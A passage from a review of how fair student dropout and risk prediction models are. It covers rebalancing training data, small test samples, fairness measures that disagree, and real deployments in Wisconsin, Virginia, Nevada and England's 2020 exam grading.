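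Raftopoulos and colleagues cite a review by Idowu that found no strict trade-off between fairness and accuracy in education. The table is consistent with that conclusion, since gaps sometimes narrowed with little loss of accuracy, but there may be a real loss that most of these experiments were too small to detect.

### Why public policy projects found even smaller losses

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani reported changes of less than one percentage point in their four public policy projects, including the one on school dropout in El Salvador. Their figure is lower than some of the losses in the table, but it measures precision only among the fixed number of people each programme could help. The student studies count correct predictions for all students, including those ranked far from the top.

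The methods of narrowing gaps also differ in how they change the ranking. The separate thresholds that Rodolfa and colleagues used only change which students near the cut-offs are selected. Adversarial training and the disparate impact remover can change the order throughout the list, and calibrated equalized odds deliberately discards some students' scores. Separate thresholds should therefore lose less accuracy for the same reduction in a recall gap, at least when the original model ranks students well.

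Rodolfa and colleagues also tested their thresholds on a later year's data, which none of the student studies in the table did. A college could do the same with its own records by fixing the number of tutoring places, choosing thresholds on one year's students, and counting how many at-risk students in each group would have been on the next year's list. This would show how many students gain or lose help, which is easier to judge than a one-point change in accuracy.

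## How far the experiments can be trusted

Most published tests of balancing are too small to distinguish a real change in fairness from chance. Many also reuse the same few public datasets, and some measure accuracy on records that no longer resemble a real student intake.

### Recall measured on 20 students

Suppose a test set contains 20 at-risk students from a small group and the model flags 12 of them, a recall of 60%. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or 11 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 21 points, and the model's true recall for students like these could plausibly be anywhere between 40% and 80%. If the larger group has 200 at-risk students and the same true recall, the measured gap in recall between the groups will average about 9 points, and in nearly two tests out of five it will be 10 points or more.

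Twenty at-risk test students is a fairly generous number for one group. If 10% of the group is at risk and a fifth of the data is held out for testing, the full dataset needs 1,000 students from that group to provide 20. Cutting the margin of error to 5 percentage points would take about 370 at-risk test students, which means more than 18,000 students from the group.

Comparing a balanced and an unbalanced model on the same students removes some of this noise, because an unusual student affects both models. But the comparison depends on the few students whom only one model flags. If the balanced model catches three of the 20 that the unbalanced model missed, and misses one that it caught, recall rises by 10 points. If each of those four differences were equally likely to favor either model, a split at least this uneven would occur five times in eight.

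*Beyond “Biased or Not”* (Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi, 2026) simulated classifiers that made errors at the same rate in two groups, then measured the gaps that appeared anyway. In one simulation, the smaller group had ten students and the error rate was 10%. The middle 90% of differences in false positive rate ran from 12 points in the small group's favour to 19 points against it. In another, the small group had ten students, only one of whom had the positive outcome, and the true AUC was 0.9. The small group's measured AUC ranged from 0.34 below the other group's to 0.12 above it. AUC cannot exceed 1, so when a model ranks a small group well, chance can make it look much more biased against that group than in its favour.

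Choi and colleagues also analysed the dropout dataset that Endahti and colleagues had used to test SMOTE. They treated graduation as the positive outcome, so their false positives are students who dropped out but were predicted to graduate. Their model correctly identified 32% of the women who dropped out and 38% of the men. The 95% interval for that 6-point gap runs from a rate 3 points higher for women to one 15 points higher for men. Endahti and colleagues had reported that SMOTE narrowed the recall gap by 0.7 points.

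The difference in AUC was 0.032, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.069 that looks too narrow. The interval came from bootstrapping, which draws students at random with replacement, recalculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. Each draw contained 3,630 students, although the test set had only about 1,090. For a test set of about 1,090, the usual formula for the standard error of AUC gives a margin of about 0.066, which would widen the interval to between −0.03 and 0.10.

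Choi and colleagues recommend bootstrapping when a college cannot collect more data on a small group, but bootstrapping cannot add information that the sample lacks. If a model correctly flags all three at-risk students in a group, it will flag every at-risk student in every resample, and the bootstrap interval will have zero width. A Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, runs from 44% to 100% in that case. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, add that small counts bias the measures themselves, especially when comparing groups of different sizes.

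### What ABROCA looks like by chance

Borchers and Baker simulated two groups of equal size with the same true ROC curve, so any ABROCA above zero was due to chance. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test students, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 students, 97.5% of the values were above 0.03. Chance values were higher and more variable when 90% of students belonged to one group and 90% had the same outcome.

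These medians shrink roughly with the square root of the number of students, so they can be used to roughly check Sha and colleagues' results. Their OULAD test set had about 4,960 records, so chance alone would produce an ABROCA of about 0.013. The unbalanced model's 0.041 is well above that, so it probably reflects a real difference in how well the model performs for men and women. The ranking of the balancing techniques is much less certain, because their ABROCA values ran only from 0.018 to 0.050, and the difference between two groups' AUCs has a margin of error of about 0.025 on a test set of that size. Testing every technique on the same students cancels some of that error, but nobody has calculated how much.

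Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated how often a test that reshuffles students' group labels detects a real difference in AUC between groups. With 1,000 test students in two equal groups, it reached the usual 80% detection rate only when the AUCs differed by at least 0.1. Detecting a difference of 0.05 often took well over 2,000 students. When either the groups or the outcomes were split 90 to 10, the test usually missed even a difference of 0.1 with 2,000 students. According to Borchers, test sets in higher education research rarely exceed 2,000 students. Developers therefore have little chance of seeing whether balancing the data worked for the groups it was meant to help.

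Shuffling can also make chance gaps look smaller than they are when base rates differ. If few students in the small group are at risk, a shuffled version of the group will contain more at-risk students than the real one. Shuffling group labels separately among at-risk students and the rest avoids this.

### Test sets that no longer resemble the students

A large test set can still mislead if the researchers have balanced it, because precision depends on the base rate p:

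precision = recall × p / [recall × p + false alarm rate × (1 − p)]

Balancing the test set inflates precision and can also make differences between groups disappear. The table shows groups with base rates of 10% and 30%, each with a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 20%.

| | Real mix of outcomes | Outcomes balanced within each group |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, group A | 25% | 75% |
| Precision, group B | 56% | 75% |
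| Share flagged, group A | 24% | 40% |
| Share flagged, group B | 32% | 40% |
| Accuracy, group A | 78% | 70% |
| Accuracy of flagging nobody, group A | 90% | 50% |

The balanced test shows no gap in predictive parity or demographic parity, but the gaps on the real records are 31 and 8 points, respectively. In group A, the model scores 20 points higher than flagging nobody on the balanced records but 12 points lower on the real ones.

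Readers can often correct for a balanced test set. If a paper reports 90% precision and 90% recall on balanced data, the model's false alarm rate is 10%. At a college where a tenth of students are at risk, its precision would be 50%. This correction works if the researchers only copied or deleted test records at random, and if no copies of test records leaked into the training data. It fails if the test set contains synthetic records made with SMOTE, because the model's recall on those may differ from its recall on real students.

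### Two outcomes or three

*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* avoids this mistake. The researchers applied a variant of SMOTE only to the training data and tested on real students. Their paper is about how to treat students who are still enrolled, a choice that most dropout studies make without discussion. Endahti and colleagues and Choi and colleagues deleted these students, which raises the dropout rate from 32% to 39%. Other researchers merge them with one of the other outcomes.

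Merging outcomes can hide a gap between men and women. With all three outcomes kept separate, the largest demographic parity gap was 23.5 points, but a model trained to separate enrolled students from everyone else had a gap of only 4.2 points. After oversampling, the gaps were 21.5 and 2.5 points, still a difference of 19 points.

This follows partly from the definition of the three-outcome measure, which takes the largest gap over all outcomes. For the same predictions, it can never be smaller than the gap for any single outcome. A college that only wants to find dropouts has good reason to measure the gap for dropout alone.

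Merging outcomes can also inflate the accuracy gap between groups. Across the four combinations of sex and international status, accuracy differed by up to 24 points when the model predicted three outcomes, and by up to 40 points when it only separated enrolled students from the rest. The two-outcome model correctly classified 42% of enrolled students and 92% of the others, so its accuracy for a group depended heavily on the share of that group still enrolled. With oversampling, merging widened the gap by 5 points instead of 16.

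Oversampling did not reliably narrow the gaps between groups. The odds gap in the table is the largest difference between groups in how often students with a given outcome receive a given prediction. All figures are in points.

| Groups and measure | Three outcomes, original | Three outcomes, oversampled | Dropout against the rest, original | Dropout against the rest, oversampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
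| Sex, parity gap | 23.5 | 21.5 | 19.2 | 17.4 |
| Sex, odds gap | 14.9 | 16.5 | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| International status, parity gap | 17.2 | 15.6 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| International status, odds gap | 41.6 | 36.1 | 22.4 | 23.0 |
| Both traits, parity gap | 48.4 | 43.6 | 32.1 | 25.7 |
| Both traits, odds gap | 61.4 | 90.0 | 32.6 | 47.6 |

The rise from 61 to 90 points could be due to chance, because the dataset includes only about 30 international men, or three in each of the ten rounds of testing. One student can change a rate in that group by 33 to 100 points, and taking the largest of many gaps selects for such chance results. The figures for men and women are based on far more students, and oversampling changed each of those gaps by two points or less.

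### How measures disagree about the same predictions

The conclusion can depend on the measure, even when the test set is large and the predicted outcome is sensible. Le Quy and colleagues trained several models to predict which American law students would pass the bar exam, and compared white students with all others. The table restates their results so that "flagged" means predicted to fail, and gives gaps in points.

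| Model | Balanced accuracy | Share flagged | Recall | False alarm rate | Share of unflagged students who pass | ABROCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.63 | 20.0 | 17.0 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 0.034 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.78 | 52.5 | 34.4 | 46.7 | 1.3 | 0.032 |
| Neural network | 0.66 | 23.7 | 42.7 | 12.4 | 7.5 | 0.034 |
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 18.6 | 0.083 |
| Agarwal's fairness method | 0.58 | 3.3 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 18.0 | 0.037 |

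The support vector machine is the fairest of these models on the first three gaps but the least fair on the last two measures, where naive Bayes is the fairest. Like AdaFair, the support vector machine flagged almost nobody, so the pass rate among its unflagged students in each group is close to that group's overall pass rate, and the overall rates differ by 19 points.

A college offering tutoring might prefer naive Bayes to the neural network because its gap in recall is smaller, while one rejecting applicants might prefer the neural network because its gap in false alarms is much smaller. Le Quy and colleagues used a single split and default settings, so the models might rank differently with another split or other settings. That doesn't weaken the point that the fairer model depends on the measure, since every row describes one set of predictions.

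Disagreement and noise can combine, as in another of their datasets, which covers 131 students at three Indian colleges. The accuracy figures imply a test set of 40, with only four students in the lower-scoring class. The results are consistent with those four being two men and two women. With two of each, the gap between the men's and women's misclassification rates could only be 0, 50 or 100 percentage points. Four of the six models had a gap of 50 points, a difference of one student.

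Measured fairness also depends on the pass mark. When Le Quy and colleagues raised it from 4 to 16 out of 20 in data from two Portuguese schools, the recall gap and ABROCA tended to shrink, while the gaps in flags and false alarms tended to grow.

### The same few datasets

Sha, Opoku, Raftopoulos, Liu and their colleagues all used OULAD. Le Quy, Liu, Hou and Chen, Lin and Stinar, and *Beyond Performance* used data from the two Portuguese schools. Agreement among studies that share a dataset is weaker evidence than it appears, because an oddity of that cohort can affect all their results. A method that works on OULAD's distance learners may not work with teenagers in a classroom.

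The best test of whether dropout models work at other universities used private records. In *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models*, Gardner, Yu and colleagues (2023) predicted which first-year students at four American public universities would fail to return the following autumn. They trained a model on each university's earlier cohorts, then tested it on the autumn 2019 cohorts at that university and the other three. In three of the 12 transfers between universities, the AUC was significantly lower than that of the university's own model, by 0.06 to 0.09. Averaging the predictions of the three outside models worked better, and the resulting AUC never differed significantly from that of the university's own model.

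The tests for two of the universities were too imprecise to show that the outside models were as good as the local models. At the smallest university, the averaged predictions had an AUC 0.025 higher than the local model's, but the margin of error was about 0.12, so they could have been substantially worse without the test detecting it.

The fairness results are even less precise. Gardner and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest AUC among four groups defined by sex and underrepresented minority status. At one university, the gap was 0.32 (standard error 0.11) for the local model and 0.49 (standard error 0.12) for a model from elsewhere, so the increase could be due to chance. They also report that 20 of 24 such gaps differed significantly from zero. But the highest of four noisy estimates always exceeds the lowest, so testing the gap against zero gives significant results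 too easily.

AUC also doesn't measure whether a model's predicted risks stay accurate at a new university, which is the hardest part of moving a model. At one of the universities 2% of first-year students left, and at another 43% did. If the two differed only in how many students left, a model from the first would rank students at the second correctly but understate their odds of leaving by a factor of 37. A student with a predicted risk of 2% would have an actual risk of 43%. Gardner and colleagues cite an earlier test by Jayaprakash and colleagues in which recall fell from 85% at the college that built the model to between 61% and 84% at four partner colleges.

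None of this tests balancing, because Gardner and colleagues did not rebalance their data. Later work on transfer and on change over time has mostly measured other things. Borchers describes a study in which Xu and colleagues moved models between courses, and another in which Deho and colleagues found that changes in the data over time affected the fairness of grade predictions. Both studies used ABROCA, and Borchers and Baker point out that neither accounted for the ABROCA values that can arise by chance.

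Colleges with little data of their own have the most to gain from a model trained elsewhere. In *Examining Algorithmic Fairness for First-Term College Grade Prediction Models*, Yanagiura, Yano and colleagues studied 2,457 first-year students at a private Japanese university, using mainly information available at enrolment. Their model ranked students less accurately in the higher-risk group and understated the risk for members of that group whose records suggested low risk. Adding 33 measures of non-academic skills raised AUC slightly but did not close the gap. Japanese universities rarely record race or family income, so most could not balance their data by those traits even if American evidence favoured it.

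### Students who disappear before the test

Researchers also change the mix of students when they deal with missing values. Le Quy and colleagues deleted incomplete records from a dataset of 5,233 American pupils, which removed 35% of the pupils. Gardner and colleagues deleted students who lacked a high school grade average or an ACT admissions test score. They describe such cases as rare. They gave students without an SAT score the median score. Neither team tested whether another approach would have changed the differences between groups.

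Deleting incomplete records can act as unplanned undersampling. Suppose half the 300 at-risk students in group B lack a test score, but only a fifth of the other 700 do. Deletion leaves 150 at-risk students and 560 others, and the base rate falls from 30% to 21%. A developer who then balances the data, or corrects the model's scores afterwards, will start from the wrong base rate. The deleted students are also missing from the test set, so the measured recall doesn't cover them, although a working system would still have to score them.

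### What a sound test of balancing must report

- The number of at-risk students and other students in each group of the test set, with the four counts of right and wrong predictions, so that readers can calculate any measure and use either outcome as positive.
- The order of the steps, confirming that the researchers split the data before balancing and left the test set in its natural mix.
- A model trained by the same algorithm on the original data, with a threshold tuned for the same purpose or set to flag the same number of students.
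- A confidence interval for the change in each gap, calculated on the same test students over repeated splits, and for ABROCA the values expected by chance.
- Calibration within each group.
- Every balancing method tried, including those that did worse.
- What happened to students with missing data or unfinished outcomes, by group.
- Results for a later year's students and, where possible, for another institution.

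## What happened where schools and colleges used predictions

Schools and vendors rarely publish how they trained the models they use. Of the cases here, only a study of Virginia's community colleges documents any rebalancing, and its researchers built the models themselves for the study. But systems in use can show what happens to students after a model scores them, which experiments on old records cannot. A model may make more mistakes about one group than another. Staff may mistake its scores for probabilities. Students who are flagged may get no help, or may only be stigmatized.

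### False alarms in Wisconsin

In April 2023, The Markup published an investigation that called Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) racially inequitable. It found that the system was wrong more often about Black and Hispanic pupils than about White pupils, and that nearly three quarters of the pupils predicted not to graduate on time did graduate. The reporter, Todd Feathers, explained in an interview, PBS Wisconsin's *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System*, that DEWS was right about 97% of the pupils it predicted would graduate, and that the state had deliberately set it to accept more false alarms. Retellings sometimes wrongly apply the error rate of nearly three quarters to all DEWS predictions, as The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), an essay by Wisconsin students, does.

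Perdomo and colleagues had the scores and outcomes of about 215,000 eighth-graders. Their rounded figures imply roughly the following for every 1,000 pupils.

| DEWS label | Pupils | Graduated on time | Did not graduate on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 110 | 77 | 33 |
| Moderate risk | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Low risk | 830 | 805 | 25 |

About 30% of high-risk labels were correct, and they caught about half of the pupils who did not graduate on time. (The table implies a graduation rate of 93%, but the real one was around 90%, so the label probably caught somewhat fewer.)

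A higher false alarm rate among Black pupils was almost inevitable because fewer of them graduated on time. In 2019–20, 94% of White pupils in Wisconsin did so, compared with 75% of Black pupils. If the high-risk label had a precision of 30% and a recall of 50% in both groups, Chouldechova's equation would give false alarm rates of about 7% for White pupils and 39% for Black pupils. The investigation's finding means that many Black pupils who were on course to graduate were labelled high risk, but given the difference in graduation rates, it does not prove that the model misjudged Black pupils.

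Perdomo and colleagues found a bias in the other direction. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating on time was 80%, White pupils had DEWS scores of around 0.35 and non-White pupils had scores closer to 0.6. A low score meant high risk, so a school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the White pupils first. Pupils with disabilities and pupils from poor families were at the same disadvantage as non-White pupils.

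The two findings are compatible, because The Markup's finding is about pupils who would have graduated anyway, while the other compares pupils at equal risk. Perdomo and colleagues recommend correcting the scores so that equal risk gives equal scores in every group. If the number of places is fixed, this correction would move non-White pupils up the list and probably widen the gap in false alarms. It would therefore help them only if flagged pupils receive useful support.

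### What a score of 60 meant

Wisconsin told its staff to read the scores as probabilities. The Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains that a pupil with a score of 60 closely resembles earlier pupils of whom 60% graduated on time. By Perdomo and colleagues' figures, if a counsellor had read the scores this way for pupils whose true risk was 20%, they would have estimated the risk at about 40% for non-White pupils and 65% for White pupils.

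In Wisconsin, DEWS scores overstated the odds that a pupil would not graduate on time by a factor of about 7 for White pupils and just under 3 for non-White pupils at the same true risk. Class balancing also inflates predicted risks, and because about 10% of Wisconsin pupils do not graduate on time, it would multiply the predicted odds by nine. But the cause of the DEWS error remains unknown. Perdomo and colleagues say the model was trained on the five most recent cohorts with known outcomes and do not mention rebalancing, and ordinary class balancing would not by itself explain why the factor differs between groups.

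The department advised schools to treat a score as a starting point for inquiry and to combine it with local information. It also let schools choose their own threshold, which made misreading scores as probabilities more serious. A school that wanted to help pupils with less than a 60% chance of graduating would naturally have set its threshold at 60 and flagged many pupils with far better chances.

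### Did a high-risk label help anyone graduate?

Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to estimate the label's effect on graduation. Comparing flagged pupils with the rest would not show this effect, because the system flagged pupils who were already likely to struggle. A pupil whose adjusted score fell just below 0.785 was labelled high-risk, and one just above it was labelled moderate-risk. Two such pupils are otherwise nearly identical, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off should be the effect of the label.

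They estimated that changing a pupil's label from moderate to high risk raised the chance of on-time graduation by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). This estimate is based on 1,888 pupils within 0.01 of the cut-off, all in districts that logged in to the system at least once a year. Changing the label from low to moderate risk raised the chance by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

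A gain of 4.8 points would be substantial, about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. The data are consistent with a gain of that size and with no effect, so they do not establish the often repeated conclusion that DEWS failed. The design measures the effect of a label on pupils near the cut-off and provides little evidence about those at the very top of the list, whom a busy counsellor would probably see first. If counsellors worked from the ranking and ignored the colours, there would be no jump in graduation rates at the cut-off even if the system helped.

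A flagged pupil who graduates counts as a false alarm, but may have graduated because the flag brought help. Among the 110 high-risk pupils in the table, the estimated effect of 4.8 points would account for about five graduates, and the top of the confidence interval would account for about 13. If the effect is similar further down the scale, most of the 77 who graduated would also have done so with a moderate-risk label.

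### Predicting from the school alone

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained two boosted-tree models on about 160,000 pupils. One used all the data, including race, test scores and attendance. The other used only facts about the school and district, such as cohort size, average maths scores and local income, so pupils with the same school and district data got the same score. The researchers tested both models on about 40,000 other pupils and looked at the 11% each model ranked most at risk.

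| The 11% ranked most at risk | Individual and school data | School and district data only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Male | 63% | 52.5% |
| Attendance rate | 88% | 91% |
| Test scores, standard deviations below average | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Of every 100 pupils the individual model selected, 39 did not graduate, compared with 32 for the school model. Perdomo and colleagues argue that this difference doesn't matter because, if help raises each pupil's chance of graduating by five points, it produces the same number of extra graduates whether that chance was 61% or 68%.

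That depends on help having the same effect on everyone who isn't already almost certain to graduate. If help instead prevents one in eight failures to graduate, helping 100 pupils from the individual list would produce 4.9 extra graduates, compared with 4.0 for 100 pupils from the school list. Perdomo and colleagues looked for differences in the effect between groups and found none, but their estimates were too imprecise to detect a difference of this size.

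The more obvious drawback of targeting by school is that it misses struggling pupils in successful districts. About 10% of test pupils were not on the school model's list even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. On the other hand, a school can spend money on smaller classes or better buildings, which flagging individual pupils can't provide, and no child has to be labelled as at risk. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools produce 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues attribute the school model's success to the state's economic and racial segregation, and they warn against assuming that it would work in places with a different make-up, such as New York City.

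### Wisconsin withdraws the scores

On 12 October 2023 the state removed the scores from its website for schools. In a letter to districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction called this a pause while it explored tools that "meet the current needs of school staff and the students they serve". The letter does not mention race, accuracy or either of that year's investigations. The department's page on the system still describes its future as under evaluation, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* gives 2023 as the system's final year.

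Graduation rates have since gone up. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal* reports that 92% of pupils graduated on time in 2024–25, the highest rate since the state adopted the current measure in 2009–10. This isn't evidence that schools are better off without DEWS, because pupils who graduated on time in 2025 started ninth grade in 2021, when their counsellors still had the scores.

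The students who wrote for The Markup had helped found their school's first Black Student Union after racist incidents. They did not know DEWS existed until a reporter contacted them, and they explain why being labelled by an algorithm upset them. Their account is good evidence that a label can hurt students who find out about it, but it cannot show whether the labels had already changed how teachers treated them. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) objects more broadly that dropout prediction carries on a long and racialized history of stigmatizing "the dropout", however accurate the system is. If that is right, balancing the training data cannot prevent the harm, which comes from the category itself. A flag that only a counsellor sees, and that leads to an offer of support open to any pupil, would avoid some of this harm.

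### Who loses support in community colleges

Nearly 40% of American colleges use some form of predictive analytics to find students who may drop out, according to an estimate cited in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?* (Bird, Castleman and Song, 2023). Bird and colleagues built two models like the ones these colleges use, with records from Virginia's community colleges. The first predicted whether a student would earn a C or better in a course. They trained it on 4.4 million course enrolments and tested it on 754,209 from 2019. The second predicted whether a student would complete a degree or certificate within six years. They trained it on 323,182 students and tested it on 62,618. Neither model used race as an input. Both were logistic regressions, and random forests gave broadly similar results.

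If a college offered support to the 30% of students with the lowest predicted chance of passing a course, 53.8% of the White students selected would pass anyway, compared with 47.2% of the Black students selected. Some Black students just outside the selected group would therefore be at greater risk than some White students inside it.

To measure the distortion, Bird and colleagues repeatedly swapped the selected White student with the highest score for the unselected Black student with the lowest, until the selected students of both races passed at the same rate. When the college selected only the bottom tenth, the swaps raised the number of Black students who got support by 23% and cut the number of White students by 14%. The share of all Black students selected rose from 14.1% to 17.3%. In the degree model, the distortion was nearly four times as large for the bottom tenth as for the bottom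 half, where the swaps raised the number of Black students by only 4.4%.

The swapping procedure probably overstates the bias, because it can start swapping students even when scores are perfectly calibrated. Suppose the cut-off is 50%. If half of the selected White students have a 20% chance of passing and half have a 40% chance, 30% pass. If three quarters of the selected Black students have a 20% chance and a quarter have a 40% chance, 25% pass. The procedure would respond to that gap by swapping. This is a minor worry for the course model, because Bird and colleagues also compared students with nearly the same score and found that White students did better at almost every level. The degree model's scores look better calibrated in the lower half, so more of its measured bias could come from the procedure.

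Judged by other measures, the models would have seemed to favour Black students in handing out support. The course model's recall was 52% for White students and 15% higher for Black students, and its precision was also higher for Black students. Earlier researchers had concluded from measures like these that such models are too pessimistic about Black students. Bird and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from the same kind of predictions because they look at who just misses out on support. That is the better question for a college deciding whom to tutor. Wisconsin's scores had the same fault as these models. The published version, *Are algorithms biased in education?* (Bird, Castleman and Song, 2025), keeps Bird and colleagues' conclusion as its main result.

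Bird and colleagues also tried a form of group balancing, training a model on a sample in which Black students were over-represented. They found no evidence that under-representation contributed much to the bias. Their test used millions of records, which makes it far stronger than the Indiana experiment with 215 students. The result is what one would expect from Kumar and Rose's simulations if much the same factors predict success in both groups, and here they largely do. When Bird and colleagues trained a separate model for each race, the two course models shared eight of their ten most important predictors and the two degree models shared nine.

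The bias did depend on how much the college knew about a student. It was more than twice as large among first-time students, who had no record at the colleges yet, as among returning students. Adding race to the inputs, or training separate models, reduced the bias in the course model with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but increased the bias in the degree model. The same team built both models from the same source, so a college can't assume that a remedy that worked for one prediction will work for another.

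### Nevada pays schools by risk score

Nevada uses predictions to allocate school funding, whereas Wisconsin used them as advice. Nevada used to give schools a small supplement for every pupil from a low-income family. Since 2023–24 it has paid a much larger one for pupils with low "GRAD scores", which the company Infinite Campus calculates from about 75 facts about each pupil, including grades, absences and how often a guardian logs in to the school's website. The scores run from 50 to 150, and The Nevada Independent reported a funding cut-off of 72.

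| | Pupils who brought extra funding | Total | Per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 271,618 | $66.9 million | $246 |
| 2023–24 | 63,049 | $197.8 million | $3,138 |
| 2024–25 | 60,727 | $200.1 million | $3,294 |

The counts and totals come from the Nevada Department of Education, and the last column is each total divided by its count. A state official gave somewhat different amounts, $303 and about $2,900, in a New York Times report that the Hawaii Tribune-Herald also published as *Nevada asked AI which students need help. The answer caused an outcry*.

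State law determined how many Nevada pupils counted as at risk, although that report said the AI system had calculated that the state's earlier estimate of the number of struggling children was far too high. Nevada Department of Education's *The Use of GRAD Score to Identify At-Risk Weighted Funding* sets out the legal definition of an at-risk pupil as one in the neediest fifth. Any model, whatever its accuracy, would therefore have produced about the same number. In 2023–24, 97,395 pupils had scores low enough to count, but schools received no at-risk money for about 34,000 of them because they already received more for those pupils as English learners or pupils with disabilities. The advocacy group Educate Nevada Now (2024) obtained a promotional video in which the company presented the adjustable cut-off as a selling point, since a state could set it to match the number of pupils it wanted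 to serve.

Whether a school gained or lost money depended on the share of its eligible pupils who stayed eligible. Funding per eligible pupil rose from $246 to about $3,100, so a school that kept 8% of its eligible pupils received about the same total as before. Carson City kept 11%, going from 2,561 eligible pupils to 289, and its funding rose from about $670,000 to $907,000. Mater Academy, a group of charter schools near Las Vegas with many poor pupils, went from well over 2,000 eligible pupils to 70. At the average rates, its funding would have fallen from roughly half a million dollars to less than a quarter of a million. One campus in Henderson had more than 250 low-income pupils, including about a dozen who were homeless, but no pupils who counted as at risk.

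In the state's defence, Guy Hobbs, who chairs its school funding commission, told legislators that money spread over most of Nevada's pupils does little for any of them, according to the Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm*. The old measure, eligibility for free or reduced-price lunches, was certainly blunt, and 82% of the state's pupils now meet it. Infinite Campus's founder, Charlie Kratsch, said the company was trying to supply accurate data and let states decide how to use it. He also said it had removed race, gender and country of birth from the inputs "under political pressure".

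The company publishes the list of factors but not their weights, and there is no public record of whether it balanced the training data. Class balancing would hardly matter here, because Nevada funds the lowest-scoring fifth of students however high or low their scores are, but balancing by group could matter because it can change students' ranking.

*Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of which pupils the scores flag. In 2023–24, before the company dropped race as an input, 46% of Black pupils counted as at risk, compared with 23% of Hispanic, 9% of White and 4% of Asian pupils. At-risk pupils also did worse in English, where 60% were at the bottom level, compared with 26% of other pupils. But Tanner and colleagues assume, without testing, that the scores predict graduation accurately. Without graduation rates for flagged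 and unflagged pupils in each group, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 37-point gap between Black and White pupils reflects a real difference in risk.

The scores were also unstable. Of the pupils who qualified for at-risk funding in 2022–23, 27% no longer qualified a year later because their scores had changed, and pupils whose scores had moved the other way replaced them. If the state had used enrolment in certain welfare programmes instead, 12% would have stopped qualifying because their enrolment had changed. Washoe County, which includes Reno, lost 36% of its at-risk pupils in a year, and its funding fell from about $15 million to $10 million. Educate Nevada Now's *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* objects that pupils can lose the support that helped them just as it starts to work. Paying by current risk does have this flaw, and a more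 accurate model would make it worse because its scores would reflect the improvement sooner.

Nevada may still change the rule. Its Commission on School Funding voted in March 2024 to remove the fixed fifth from the law, and the commission's May 2026 presentation still listed this as a possible bill (Nevada Commission on School Funding, 2026). In September 2025, the State Board of Education was reviewing other measures, including chronic absence, according to the commission's minutes (Nevada Commission on School Funding, 2025).

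### When the prediction becomes the result

England went further in the summer of 2020, using a statistical model to set grades after the pandemic forced it to cancel school exams. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. The exams regulator, Ofqual, then used the model to assign grades to the ranked pupils based on their school's results in earlier years, adjusted for the pupils' previous attainment. The model was not trained on artificially balanced data, and it was not trying to detect a rare outcome. It lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades that teachers had submitted. Universities use A-level grades to decide whom to admit.

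Strong pupils at schools with weak past results had little chance of a top grade. Pupils in very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which favoured private schools. After four days of protest, the government gave pupils the teacher's grade wherever it was higher.

Ofqual's model relied heavily on the same kind of information as Perdomo and colleagues' school model, which worked well for deciding where to send help. If a prediction based on a school's history is wrong about a pupil who needs no tutoring, that pupil is offered help unnecessarily. In England, some pupils lost a university place because of this kind of error, and no later success could restore it in time.

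### Compared with what staff would do anyway

Judgement without a model also has faults. When teachers' grades became final in England, the share of A-level entries with an A or A* rose from about a quarter to nearly two fifths in a year. Teachers had given many pupils the benefit of the doubt, and the same generosity could leave pupils who need tutoring off the list for it. A model can also pick up patterns that school leaders haven't noticed. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) points out that small districts with too few records can use data from other districts.

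The fairest comparison is between schools that have a warning system and schools where staff carry on as before. Perdomo and colleagues describe two randomized trials of this kind. The first began in 2014 in 73 schools in three Midwestern states, with roughly 38,000 students. Researchers assigned about half of the schools to adopt a system. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in those schools, but the system had no effect on suspensions or on the share of students with low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* reports that the system also reduced course failure in this trial, which Perdomo and colleagues do not mention. The schools had considerable trouble putting the system into practice. The second trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

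A Dutch field experiment by Plak and colleagues (2022) separates the effect of the predictions from the effect of counselling more clearly, because all the students had counsellors but only some counsellors received risk information. The model identified at-risk students well, but giving counsellors this information neither reduced dropout nor improved results. The counsellors may already have known who was struggling, or may have had no effective help to offer. In either case, a fairer or more accurate list would not have changed much.

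Staff can also disregard a score. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites an argument by Cowgill and Stevenson that building a social preference into predictions can backfire if the people making the final decisions don't share it. If a college rebalanced its data to flag more students from one group, its advisers might discount those flags.

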